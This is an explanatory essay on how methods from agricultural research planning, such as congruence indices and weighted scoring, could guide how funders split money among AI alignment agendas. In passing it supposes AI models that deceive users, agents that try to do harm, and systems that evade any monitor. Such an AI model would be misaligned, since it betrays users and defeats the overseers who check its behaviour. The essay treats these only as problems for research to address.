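# Setting priorities among AI alignment research agendas with methods from agricultural research planning

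## Choosing research before its results are known

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for this research, but none of them can pay for all of it. Suppose a foundation has $100 million for the coming year and five research agendas to choose from, each a line of alignment research with its own problem and approach. It can give each agenda $20 million, put everything into one, or choose something in between. It has to decide ex ante, before anyone has done the research, but the facts it would most like to know are available only ex post, after the results are in.

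Economists use the term "priority setting" for deciding in advance how to divide a research budget among programs. Planners in public agricultural research have worked on this problem since the 1960s, with methods that range from rules of thumb to models of whole markets. How much of their experience applies to AI alignment depends on what alignment funders are choosing between and how much they can know about those options.

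### Five agendas and the people who pay for them

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. If they succeed, a developer could discover that a model is deceiving its users without having to observe the deception in its behavior. Scalable oversight researchers study how to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check for themselves, for instance by having one AI system look for faults in another's answers. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, ideally before the developer releases it.

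Researchers who work on monitoring AI agents assume that some agents will try to do harm, and they design ways to detect and stop them. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little supervision. Theory, the most abstract of the five, uses mathematics, computer science and economics to work out what training will produce, including in systems that nobody has built yet. For example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which they hope would let developers predict what sort of model they will get.

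The largest funder of such work is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy that gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organizations into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Only part of this money goes to alignment research in the narrow sense. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for applicants to a research fellowship, reports that the technical team's own grants came to more than $150 million in 2025.

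Coefficient Giving approved a $160 million grant, larger than most other funders' yearly budgets, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

Government money comes in smaller amounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The institute thinks it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a newer funder. Zaremba,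 its head of AI resilience, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, but this money covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

Only estimates of funding exist for the field as a whole. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, lists eleven funders and warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it counts some money twice. It estimates that Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, will move perhaps $350 million in 2026, based on doubling a half-year count. The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans $100 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, about $30 million. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the total, so its way of choosing what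 to fund is largely the field's.

None of these budgets is as fixed as the $100 million in the example. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen also asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose some 80% of their value within two years, and how much safety funding would be lost as a result. One commenter relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% for the likelihood of such a fall, but would have guessed higher.

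Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is currently staff time rather than money, and it has simplified its procedures accordingly. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. Funders short of staff time still have to set priorities among research agendas, because a month that a grantmaker spends on theory proposals can't be spent on monitoring.

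### Deep uncertainty

Alignment funders face deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes or on the model for calculating them. If the foundation knew these probabilities, it could estimate how much another million dollars would add to the expected benefit of each of its five agendas, and move money between them until no transfer improved the total.

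Funders disagree first about what the problem is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes two challenges, preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. A funder who expects some future systems to try, whatever their designers do, will give priority to monitoring. Another, who expects a capable enough system to evade any monitor, will regard monitoring as a stopgap and prefer theory or interpretability. Better data on how often monitoring projects succeed would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how useful a successful project would be. Opinion within an organization also changes over time. Zaremba recalls that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem. The foundation now considers that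 problem critical but only one part of what a good outcome requires.

Funders also need to tell whether an agenda has worked. A wheat breeder can weigh the harvest, but how to measure alignment is itself a research topic. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, observe that evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment. Researchers don't always want the same kind of result, either. Resolution hopes either to speed up progress towards alignment that people can have more confidence in, or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Both would be valuable, but a funder who accepts both as success needs a way to compare them and to tell an informative failure from an ordinary one.

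Few alignment research agendas have finished, so there is little track record to judge them by. About two thirds of what Coefficient Giving will have committed to this work from 2024 through 2026 falls in 2026. Alignment results can also become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026, cautions that methods that work for today's models may not work for future ones. An agenda could therefore meet all its goals and still leave it unclear whether it has solved anything for the systems that matter most.

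Given these conditions, the best-known overviews of the field understandably do not rank research areas. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, sorts technical safety research into three areas (assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment). It describes the open problems in each without ranking the areas. Even settling on vocabulary was difficult, because the researchers whose proposals it combined used inconsistent definitions. The UK AI Security Institute says explicitly that its own list should not be read as a ranking, and that some areas have more detail mostly because its staff and collaborators have worked on them.

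Researchers can use a list like this to see which questions are open, but a foundation can't use it to decide how to spend $100 million. *Considerations for Determining Research Priorities* (Bantilan and Keatinge, 2007) describes priority setting as a choice among possible research activities that an organization makes "explicitly or implicitly". A funder that declines to rank its agendas still makes this choice implicitly, because by the end of the year it has spent more on some than on others.

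### Why agriculture

Agricultural research resembles alignment research in several ways that matter to a funder. Much of the money is public or charitable and pays for results that anyone may use. The benefits take a long time to arrive, since a plant breeder may need a decade to produce a new variety and farmers take years more to plant it widely. Funders must choose among many programs, such as those for rice, cassava, goats, soils and pests, and scientists in each can make an honest case for more money. Economists have documented their attempts to make these choices for decades, including their calculations.

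The history starts in the United States in the 1960s, when research administrators rated lines of work against lists of criteria and combined the ratings into scores. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture and the University of Chicago had been trying since the late 1940s to explain why American farm output grew faster than the land, labor and capital that went into it. They traced the difference largely to research, and learned to calculate rates of return on it. In the foreword to Alston, Norton and Pardey (1995), *Science under Scarcity*, the standard textbook on the subject, the economist Vernon Ruttan recounts how by the early 1970s others were adapting these calculations to plan future research. The CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centers for poorer countries, was also founded in those years, and its donors relied on a Technical Advisory Committee (TAC)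 for advice on priorities. Bantilan and Keatinge calculate that the CGIAR's revenue and spending grew by 8% a year from 1975 to 1990 but by only 1.35% a year from 1990 to 2005. Tighter funding increased the demand for planning, as Ruttan notes of the 1980s.

Alignment funders are in the opposite position, with budgets that double or triple in a year. This makes it easy to put off setting priorities, because every program can get more money and nobody has to explain why some lost out.

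Agricultural economists never fully agreed that formal planning was a good idea. Alston and colleagues report the arguments against it, which are that too much planning stifles new ideas and that research systems with rather loose planning have earned high returns. The arguments for it are that loosely planned systems adjust slowly to society's needs and that people who spend scarce public money should account for how they spend it. Alston and colleagues think structured, quantitative methods help more with choosing between broad programs than with choosing individual projects. At the project level, fine-tuning may not be worth the resources it takes, measurement is harder, and scientists who must follow a planner's detailed instructions lose the freedom that makes them productive.

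This advice can help alignment funders decide what to rank. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. A formal model would probably have added little to the expert reviewers' judgment of those applications. Deciding whether to spend twice as much on scalable oversight as on theory is a broader problem, closer to the ones agricultural economists designed their tools for.

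### Ruttan's two questions, and a third

Most of those tools are meant to answer two questions that Ruttan set out in *Agricultural Research Policy* in 1982. The first is what advances in knowledge or technology are possible if resources go to a particular commodity, problem or discipline. The second is what the new knowledge or technology would be worth to society if the research succeeded. For interpretability, the questions might be whether researchers with a given amount of money could learn to detect deception from a model's internal workings, and how much safer people would be if they did.

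Ruttan argued that only scientists at the leading edge of a problem can say with any authority what research on it might achieve. He thought the value of success should be judged by formal social and economic analysis, since scientists' and research managers' intuitions about it are no more reliable than a planner's intuitions about the science. An expert on cassava disease knows whether a resistant plant is feasible, but that expertise is little help in predicting how the plant would affect food prices or the incomes of the poor.

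In alignment, the same people usually answer both questions. An interpretability researcher who explains what the field might find in five years will generally go on to explain how much it would matter. On Ruttan's view, listeners should trust the researcher only on the first question, though they have no obvious reason to make that distinction. It is also hard to know whom to ask about the second. Agriculture has a profession of economists with price data and models of supply and demand. The nearest equivalent in alignment is a scattered group of forecasters, risk modelers and policy researchers, who share all of the field's disagreement about what the problem is.

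Fuglie, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Analysis to Inform Priorities for International Agricultural Research*, add a third question that they think every public funder must also face: is there a compelling need, or a unique role, for this institution to do the research? Companies, universities, national institutes and farmers innovate too. A public funder has the strongest case for supporting research when private firms cannot profit from it, for example because they cannot protect the invention from copying or farmers cannot afford it. Elsewhere, it risks duplicating or crowding out research that others would have done anyway.

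The third question may be the most pressing for alignment. AI companies already invest substantially in the safety of their models, as Zaremba acknowledges, and they have commercial reasons to want models that are reliable and follow instructions. Regulations and the companies' own commitments also require them to assess risks, so some testing for dangerous capabilities will go on whether or not a foundation pays for it. Without a foundation's money, it is less certain that anyone will do independent testing or produce theory that any competitor could read and use. The field has at least eleven funders, so each also has to consider what the others will cover.

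The Alignment Project judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Feasibility and team capability belong to Ruttan's first question, and relevance and actionability roughly to the second. None of the five criteria covers whether somebody else would have funded the work.

### Precedence and its alternatives

The most common way to set a research budget is precedence, which means making small changes to last year's budget. Critics tend to underrate this method. It costs almost nothing and requires no forecasts, and if past allocations were sensible, next year's will be nearly as sensible. It also gives research teams the continuity that long projects need. A breeding program that loses its funding in year six may also lose the first five years' work.

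Budgeting by precedence preserves past mistakes along with good judgment. A program that has run out of promising ideas keeps its share, while a new program gets nothing, because a percentage increase on zero is zero. This is a serious defect in a young field, where the early allocations reflect who happened to apply. Precedence also gives poor guidance when the total budget changes fast. A funder whose budget triples can triple every line, but that assumes every agenda can use three times the money equally well, a strong claim that nobody has checked.

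Coefficient Giving only partly follows precedence, the practice of making small changes to last year's budget. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an account of its hiring needs, lists renewals of past grantees among its main sources of grants, but with a special focus on scaling up the best performers, which adds selection to precedence. Coefficient Giving also creates new organizations where it sees a gap, and its largest AI safety grant went to one of these, which small changes to last year's budget could not have produced.

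Agricultural planners have three main formal methods for choosing among research programs. Congruence, or parity, funds each program in proportion to the size of what it could improve, which for a crop is the value of the harvest. In a scoring model, experts rate the programs on several criteria, and the ratings are weighted and combined. Economic surplus analysis estimates how much consumers and producers together would gain if research lowered the cost of production. Congruence generally needs the least information, scoring needs more, and economic surplus analysis needs the most.

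### Where the comparison is weak

Economists can compare the benefits of rice research and dairy research in the same unit because rice and milk have market prices, which don't depend on the debate over which research to fund. Alignment has no market price. A funder could instead use the value of the harm that an agenda would prevent, but that value depends on how likely the harm is and how much of it the agenda would avert, and experts disagree about both. Any other substitute for a price would also depend on disputed judgments.

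Adoption is also easier to predict for crops than for alignment research. Bantilan and Keatinge stress that research on a new technology benefits society only after farmers adopt it, and that some will not, even when it is plainly an improvement. But millions of farmers decide separately, so planners can use the spread of earlier varieties to estimate what share of farmers will adopt the next one. The users of alignment research are mainly the few companies that develop the most advanced models. A single company's decision can move adoption from nothing to a large part of the market, or keep it at nothing, so planners have no smooth curve of past adoption to extrapolate.

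Farmers and AI developers also have different incentives to adopt new research. A farmer who turns down a better seed bears most of the loss at the next harvest, and so has good reason to evaluate the seed carefully. An AI developer that rejects a safety method because it slows a release may benefit from doing so, while other people bear much of the added risk.

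## Congruence: funding in proportion to the size of the problem

If a country's rice is worth twice as much as its cassava, then under the congruence rule, rice research gets twice as much money. A planner who uses the rule needs to know the value of what each program's research could improve and the amount spent on that research.

### Measuring the distance from the rule

Boyce and Evenson (1975), in *National and International Agricultural Research and Extension Programs*, proposed an index of how closely an actual budget follows the rule. As Alston and colleagues give it, the formula is

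CI = 1 − Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)²

where Sᵢ is program i's share of the total value, Rᵢ is its share of research spending, and Σ means that one adds up the squared differences for all the programs. Suppose three programs have value shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and spending shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, their squares add up to 0.18, and the index is 0.82.

An index of 1 means that spending matches value exactly. The minimum, −1, occurs when one program has all the value and another has all the money. In this example, 30% of the budget would have to move for spending to match value, even though the index of 0.82 seems close to 1.

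Salmon (1983), in *Congruence of Agricultural Research in Indonesia 1974-1978*, used two measures that are easier to interpret. The first is the share of the budget that would have to move to make funding proportional to value. The second is the congruence ratio, a program's share of spending divided by its share of value, so a program with a ratio of 0.5 gets half of what proportional funding would give it. In 1978 Indonesia's food crops had a ratio of 0.56 and its livestock a ratio of 4.29. Salmon's figures imply that food crops made up about two thirds of the value of output and got 37% of the research money, while livestock made up 8% of the value and got 33%. About 36% of the budget would have had to move. The Boyce-Evenson index for the same year works out at 0.84, from which a reader would hardly expect a mismatch that large.

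### When a proportional budget is the best one

Spending in proportion to value gives the largest total benefit only under particular conditions. Suppose the benefit of a program is k × V × ln(x), where V is the value of what the research could improve, x is spending, ln is the natural logarithm and k is a constant that is the same for every program. Each doubling of spending then adds the same benefit, so the second million dollars adds less than the first.

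Under this formula, one more dollar for a program adds kV/x. If kV/x is higher for rice than for cassava, moving a dollar from cassava to rice raises the total. The planner can keep raising the total this way until kV/x is the same for every program, which happens when x is proportional to V. With $100 million and value shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best budget is $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, as the congruence rule implies.

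Suppose research opportunity differs, so that a dollar achieves more in some programs than in others. Each program then has its own constant, a, in place of the common k, and its best budget is proportional to a × V. If the third program is three times as promising as each of the other two, the products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the best budgets are about $36 million, $21 million and $43 million, with the most money going to the smallest problem.

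The result also depends on the assumption that benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. If they grow with the square root instead, the best budget for each program is proportional to the square of V, and with equal opportunity the largest program gets about $66 million instead of $50 million. The logarithm also implies, without any evidence about research, that no program should ever be closed, because it makes the first dollar spent on any program enormously valuable.

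Wiebe, Sulser and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling impacts of faster productivity growth to inform the CGIAR initiative*, state that the rule requires opportunities for productive research to be the same in every commodity, and the value of an innovation to be proportional to the value of the commodity. Salmon adds that the rule also assumes that research turns money into results within a single period, and that work on one crop has no effect on the others. The last assumption fits alignment poorly, because a method for reading a model's internal state could also improve the monitoring of AI agents.

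Ruttan thought that neither condition was likely to hold. He still recommended congruence as a starting point, and wanted planners to justify any departure from it explicitly. Alston and colleagues prefer congruence to precedence but expect both to be poor decision rules, since a planner who looks only at value and spending leaves out the chance of success, the likely gain and adoption, all of which enter the efficiency index used in scoring. They think congruence is useful mainly for finding programs with a low ratio, and they add that a low ratio may be justified.

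### Crops and livestock in 103 countries

Fuglie and colleagues applied the rule in 2022 to agriculture in 103 low- and middle-income countries, leaving out China, Brazil and a few others. They valued each country's average harvests for 2017 to 2019 at world average prices. Then they multiplied that value by the share of the country's people living on less than $1.90 a day, which gives more weight to the crops of poor countries.

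They also tried to estimate the benefits of research more directly. In linked models of world farming and the wider economy, they raised the yield of one group of commodities to 25% above its 2010 level by 2030, kept the other yields fixed, and calculated the effects on incomes, hunger, land use and greenhouse gas emissions. They repeated this for each group and divided a notional research budget in proportion to the gains. The table shows each group's percentage share of the budget under four measures of value.

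| Commodity group | Production value | Poverty-weighted value | Income gain | Hunger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereals | 24.6 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 49.8 |
| Roots, tubers and bananas | 9.8 | 16.5 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Oil crops | 2.7 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Pulses | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 25.1 | 23.0 | 43.6 | 11.8 |
| Cash crops | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Livestock | 29.9 | 23.7 | 12.6 | 0.0 |

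Weighting by poverty moves only about 11% of the budget, most of it from livestock to root crops and bananas, which are very important in sub-Saharan Africa. Replacing production value with the simulated income gain moves about 25%, and replacing it with the reduction in hunger moves about 45%. Two funders could therefore follow the congruence rule and accept the same model, yet one would give fruit and vegetables 44% of its money because it cared about income, and the other would give them 12% because it cared about hunger.

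*Multidimensional impacts from international agricultural research* (2022), the journal version of the study, offers explanations for the largest gaps between production value and simulated income. Demand for fruit and vegetables will probably grow quickly as people become richer, so today's production understates their future importance. Production value overstates the importance of livestock, because much of the value of meat and milk comes from the crops that the animals eat. A planner who uses the gross value of livestock therefore credits livestock research with the value of the feed. In the simulation, more productive livestock increased the number of people at risk of hunger by about 4 million, because demand for feed raised the price of staple crops. Livestock's share in the last column is zero for this reason.

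Even when they simulate the gains, Fuglie and colleagues assume the same 25% rise in yields for every group and do not estimate how much research money each would need to achieve it. They suggest using the rule only to divide money between broad programs, and comparing costs and benefits more fully for the projects within each one.

### Do all crops offer equal opportunities?

The assumption of equal opportunity can be far from true. Fuglie and colleagues report estimates, based on nearly 150 studies, of the total gains since 1960 from new crop technologies developed at CGIAR centers. The gains were $638 billion for rice and $0.3 billion for bananas and plantains. The rice crop in the 103 countries is worth about $194 billion a year, against $26 billion for bananas and plantains, so the congruence rule would give rice between seven and eight times as much research money, even though its past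 gains were more than 2,000 times as large.

The CGIAR spent different amounts on different crops, which explains some of the difference. But if a dollar of research produced benefits in proportion to the value of the crop, rice would have needed about 280 times as much spending as bananas to produce these figures, and more if returns diminish. Differences in opportunity more plausibly explain most of the gap, and Fuglie and colleagues also think they explain a large part of it. Some benefits of banana research may be missing from the figures because nobody did the field studies to document them.

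Cassava and potatoes make a less extreme comparison. They are worth $39 billion and $32 billion a year, so the rule implies similar budgets for them. The documented gains from past research are over $100 billion for cassava and between $10 billion and $50 billion for potatoes. A planner following the rule would have missed a difference of at least two to one, even though both are starchy root crops with decades of evidence behind them. Alignment funders have much less evidence for estimating how much their agendas differ.

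Some planners have tried to correct for this within the rule. Alston and colleagues mention that Derek Byerlee and Michael Morris multiplied the value of production by expected research progress, the strength of local research and the incidence of poverty. That amounts to estimating a as well as V, and Alston and colleagues consider it closer to scoring than to congruence.

### What could replace the value of a crop

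Risk managers already use something like congruence. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organizations to put effort into reducing risks in proportion to the expected harm. To apply this to alignment research, a funder needs a figure for each agenda to use in place of the value of the harvest.

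The commercial value of AI systems, though set by a market, can't be used to distinguish between most alignment agendas. Interpretability, scalable oversight and monitoring all concern the same models from the same few companies, so the industry's entire revenue could be counted toward each. Revenue also measures how much people use AI, which is at best loosely related to how much harm an unsafe system could do.

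Expert ratings of harm are a better candidate, and Saeri and colleagues' survey, organized at MIT, is a large recent source of them. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give their judgments anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study covered 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. For each risk within their expertise, participants estimated how likely the harm was to reach each level of a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

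The average severity scores are almost useless for dividing a budget. The five highest all lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so a funder who used them would give those five risks nearly equal amounts. The steps of the scale are also very large. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means anything up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. The congruence rule only works with a measure on which doubling the number means doubling the size of the problem, and a risk with an average score of 4 isn't twice as bad as one with a score of 2.

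The probability of a catastrophe is one measure of a problem's size. If organizations and governments only continue their existing practices, the experts' average estimate of this probability is 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The results imply about 17% for AI misalignment, and the estimate for false information is 12.8%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines misalignment as AI that acts against ethical standards or human goals.

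However, "catastrophic" covers harms ranging from a financial loss of just over $100 billion to human extinction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. Someone who funds alignment research mainly to prevent extinction would give misalignment far more weight than the figures of 17 and 21.5 imply, if they think its worst outcomes are worse and more likely than those of the other risks.

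The survey also offers a third possible measure, how much harm people could prevent, which is closer to the simulated gains for crops. The experts estimated the risks again, assuming that organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. But the experts presumably had in mind laws and company practices as well as research, and Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall.

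The ranking changes again when experts are asked which risks worry them most. Every expert could choose three of the 24 risks; 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity.

### An index for alignment, and how it changes

The probability of catastrophe is probably the most usable of these measures, so it can serve for a rough calculation with the five agendas described earlier. The survey covers risks rather than research agendas, so each agenda has to be matched to a risk. Suppose that interpretability, scalable oversight, monitoring and theory all address misalignment and each get its value of 17, while dangerous-capability evaluations get the 21.5 for dangerous capabilities. Even this matching is debatable, because lack of transparency or interpretability is itself one of the 24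 risks, and interpretability research could reasonably be matched to that one.

No public figures show spending by agenda for the whole field, but staff numbers can substitute for them. A public catalogue of technical AI safety research gives a range of full-time staff for most lines of work, such as 100 to 200 people for reverse engineering neural networks. The table adds up the midpoints of these ranges, counting "100+" as 100.

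| Agenda | Staff | Share of staff (%) | Share of value (%) | Congruence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 660 | 65 | 19 | 3.4 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 175 | 17 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Monitoring | 83 | 8 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Scalable oversight | 50 | 5 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Theory | 44 | 4 | 19 | 0.2 |

These numbers are very rough. Several researchers appear under more than one line of work, and the catalogue has no staff estimate for debate, one of the main approaches to scalable oversight. Staff numbers also understate the cost of research that needs a lot of computing. Taken at face value, the numbers give an index of 0.73, and 46% of the staff would have to move from interpretability to other agendas for the field to be congruent.

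That conclusion depends on the choice of categories. Interpretability, scalable oversight, monitoring and theory all address misalignment, so a planner might reasonably merge them into one program. If the planner counts the survey's value of 17 once for the merged program, the index is 0.70 and evaluations are badly understaffed, with 17% of the staff and 56% of the value. If the planner instead adds the four agendas' values to get 68, the index is 0.99 and the field is almost perfectly congruent.

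Splitting an agenda into smaller ones can make it look underfunded. The 660 people in interpretability belong to fourteen lines of work in the catalogue. If each of these counts as an agenda and gets a value of 17, the index for the whole field is 0.97. Interpretability as a whole then has 77% of the value but only 65% of the staff, which would appear to justify expanding it, even though neither the staffing nor the experts' answers have changed.

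The index is part of the problem because it squares the differences, so several small differences count for less than one large difference of the same total. In the three-crop example, splitting the first and third programs in half raises the index from 0.82 to 0.91, although 30% of the budget is still in the wrong place. Merging the first and third programs instead raises it to a perfect 1, since their combined shares of value and spending are equal. Anyone who uses this index to compare two research systems should check that both use categories of similar size.

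The more serious problem is that risks don't add up the way crop values do. In Fuglie and colleagues' data, rice is worth $194 billion, wheat $51 billion, maize $45 billion and the minor grains $22 billion, for a cereal total of $312 billion. A planner can split or merge cereal programs without changing that total. But every agenda meant to prevent a misalignment catastrophe addresses the same 17% chance of one, so counting that risk once per agenda gives a field more weight just for dividing its work into more agendas.

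The survey's categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They also caution against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe from the separate estimates, because they did not ask about that chance and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

A funder could avoid the double counting by estimating how much of the risk each agenda would remove on its own, since those amounts could be added up, at least roughly. But a funder who can make these estimates no longer needs congruence, which is attractive because it doesn't require a forecast of what the research will achieve.

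### Neglected areas and underrated ones

Many alignment funders know a similar idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members often compare causes by scale (how large the problem is), tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets). In one common version, they multiply the three, with neglectedness measured as one divided by current spending. This gives a × V / x, which is also the benefit of one more dollar in the derivation above.

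This method therefore reduces to congruence if one assumes that all the options are equally tractable. The two are still easy to confuse, because both draw attention to areas with little money. Research on a crop that hardly anyone grows is neglected, and under the congruence rule it should be, because the crop produces little value for research to improve. Neglectedness is a reason to fund something only in combination with scale and tractability.

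Another difference is that people who compare causes normally consider everyone's spending, while a research manager who applies congruence usually considers one institution's budget. If a foundation with $100 million divided its own money by the value shares in the table, it would give interpretability about $19 million. If it wanted the whole field to be congruent, it would give interpretability nothing until the other four agendas had added about 2,500 people between them, which is more than twice the field's present staff on these numbers.

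The Alignment Project, the UK-led fund, has a selection rule of this general kind. It says its research agenda deliberately concentrates on areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". Calling an area underrated, rather than neglected, implies that others have misjudged its worth, so the fund needs a view about how promising the research is as well as how little money it gets. In terms of the derivation, the fund is looking for areas where a × V is large compared with x, and it relies on its own judgment for a. Outside researchers can check staff numbers, but they would find it hard to check that judgment. The UK AI Security Institute also invites proposals on problems that are not on its list, which leaves some room for disagreement.

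The usual objection to funding neglected areas is that they may be neglected for a good reason. Researchers choose what to work on partly by what they think will succeed, so a small staff may be a sign of poor prospects. Fuglie and colleagues note that low spending on crops with little evidence of benefits from research may itself reflect scientists' doubts. Alston and colleagues note that years of funding build up skills and experience, which can make the next dollar more productive in an established area than in a field starting from nothing. But they also note that a heavily funded area may have used up its best opportunities, and they think too little is known about how research produces knowledge to say in general which effect is stronger.

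On the other hand, funding often goes to research that is convenient rather than promising, as seems to have happened in Indonesia. Australia put more than 97% of its agricultural aid to the country into livestock projects, and Salmon suggests this was because Australian scientists were familiar with livestock. The Indonesian government may then have matched this money, which would have moved the national budget further from congruence. These funding decisions did not show that research on rice or cassava was unpromising. The same distortion could affect alignment. Many machine learning graduates can start on interpretability experiments with the skills they already have, while few people have the mathematical background for the theory agendas. Companies also have more reason to pay for work they can use on their current models.

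The objection is still a good one for any particular area, and the congruence figures help make it precise. The table lists 44 people in theory and 660 in interpretability, and gives both areas the same value. Under the logarithmic formula, that division is right only if interpretability is 15 times as promising as theory. Some funders may believe this, and Ruttan would advise them to say so and explain why. If their reason is that theory has been tried and failed, they should be able to name the serious attempts. Several of the theory agendas in the catalogue have between one and ten people working on them, so it is hard to tell whether they are dead ends or have hardly been tried.

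## Scoring: combining several criteria into one ranking

The congruence rule requires planners to choose one measure of value, but most funders care about several criteria. Scoring combines these into one ranking. According to NAARM's *Scoring or Weighted Criteria Technique*, a teaching page from India's academy for agricultural research managers, planners have tried scoring more often than any other formal method of ranking agricultural research. A 2025 survey ranked areas of AI safety research in a similar way.

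### From objectives to a ranking

Suppose a national research director has to rank programs on maize, potatoes and beans. The director first agrees on objectives with the government. In a sample questionnaire by Alston and colleagues, the objectives are to raise the average standard of living, to help small farms in a mountain region, and to reduce year-to-year swings in farm income. Each objective then needs a criterion that people can measure or estimate for every program. For helping the mountain farms, the criterion might be the share of each crop that those farms grow.

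Policymakers then set the weights by giving 100 points to the average standard of living and adding points for each other objective they consider important. If they add 30 for the mountain farms and 20 for steadier incomes, the total is 150, and dividing each objective's points by that total gives weights of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13.

Scientists and economists then rate each program on each criterion, often from 1 to 5. The ratings in this table are invented.

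| Program | Living standards (0.67) | Mountain farms (0.20) | Steady incomes (0.13) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Potatoes | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Beans | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.8 |

The score for maize is 0.67 × 5 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.13 × 2, or about 4.0, which puts it first. If the policymakers had weighted the three objectives equally, maize would have come last with 3.0, behind potatoes with 4.0 and beans with 3.7.

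Alston and colleagues insist on separating weights, which express how much the funder wants something, from ratings, which express how much of it a program is likely to deliver. In many of the studies they reviewed, the people doing the scoring mixed up the two.

Finally, the director and the scientists discuss the ranking and may revise the numbers if the result seems absurd. NAARM accepts this but warns against adjusting the results "until they merely reflect existing prejudices".

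### The CGIAR's 1992 exercise

The CGIAR's Technical Advisory Committee made the most ambitious early attempt to link scores to budgets. By 1992 some 40 donors were giving about $250 million a year to 18 research institutes. The committee's earlier priority papers had relied mainly on its members' judgment. In 1986 the donors asked for more quantitative analysis, and in 1989 they asked the committee to connect its priorities to how money was allocated.

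The CGIAR's Technical Advisory Committee reviewed the available methods in *TAC's Approach to CGIAR Priority Assessment* (1988). It expected formal models to make its reasoning more open, because anyone who uses one has to state their objectives and assumptions. It also warned that a scoring model might "merely pool ignorance".

*Setting Agricultural Research Priorities* (McCalla and Ryan, August 1992) describes what the CGIAR's Technical Advisory Committee did next. McCalla chaired the committee, and Ryan directed ICRISAT, the CGIAR's institute for crops in the semi-arid tropics. The full results are in the committee's *Review of CGIAR Priorities and Strategies* (1994).

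The committee divided the developing world into 21 zones by climate and region. Each zone's baseline was the average of its shares of the developing world's farm production value, poor people and usable land. Sub-Saharan Africa had 9.1% of the production value, 16.2% of the poor and 29.4% of the land, so its baseline was 18.2%. Production value alone would have given it half as much. The committee did not want to rely too heavily on production value, partly because many of its price data were poor. It included land to represent sustainability.

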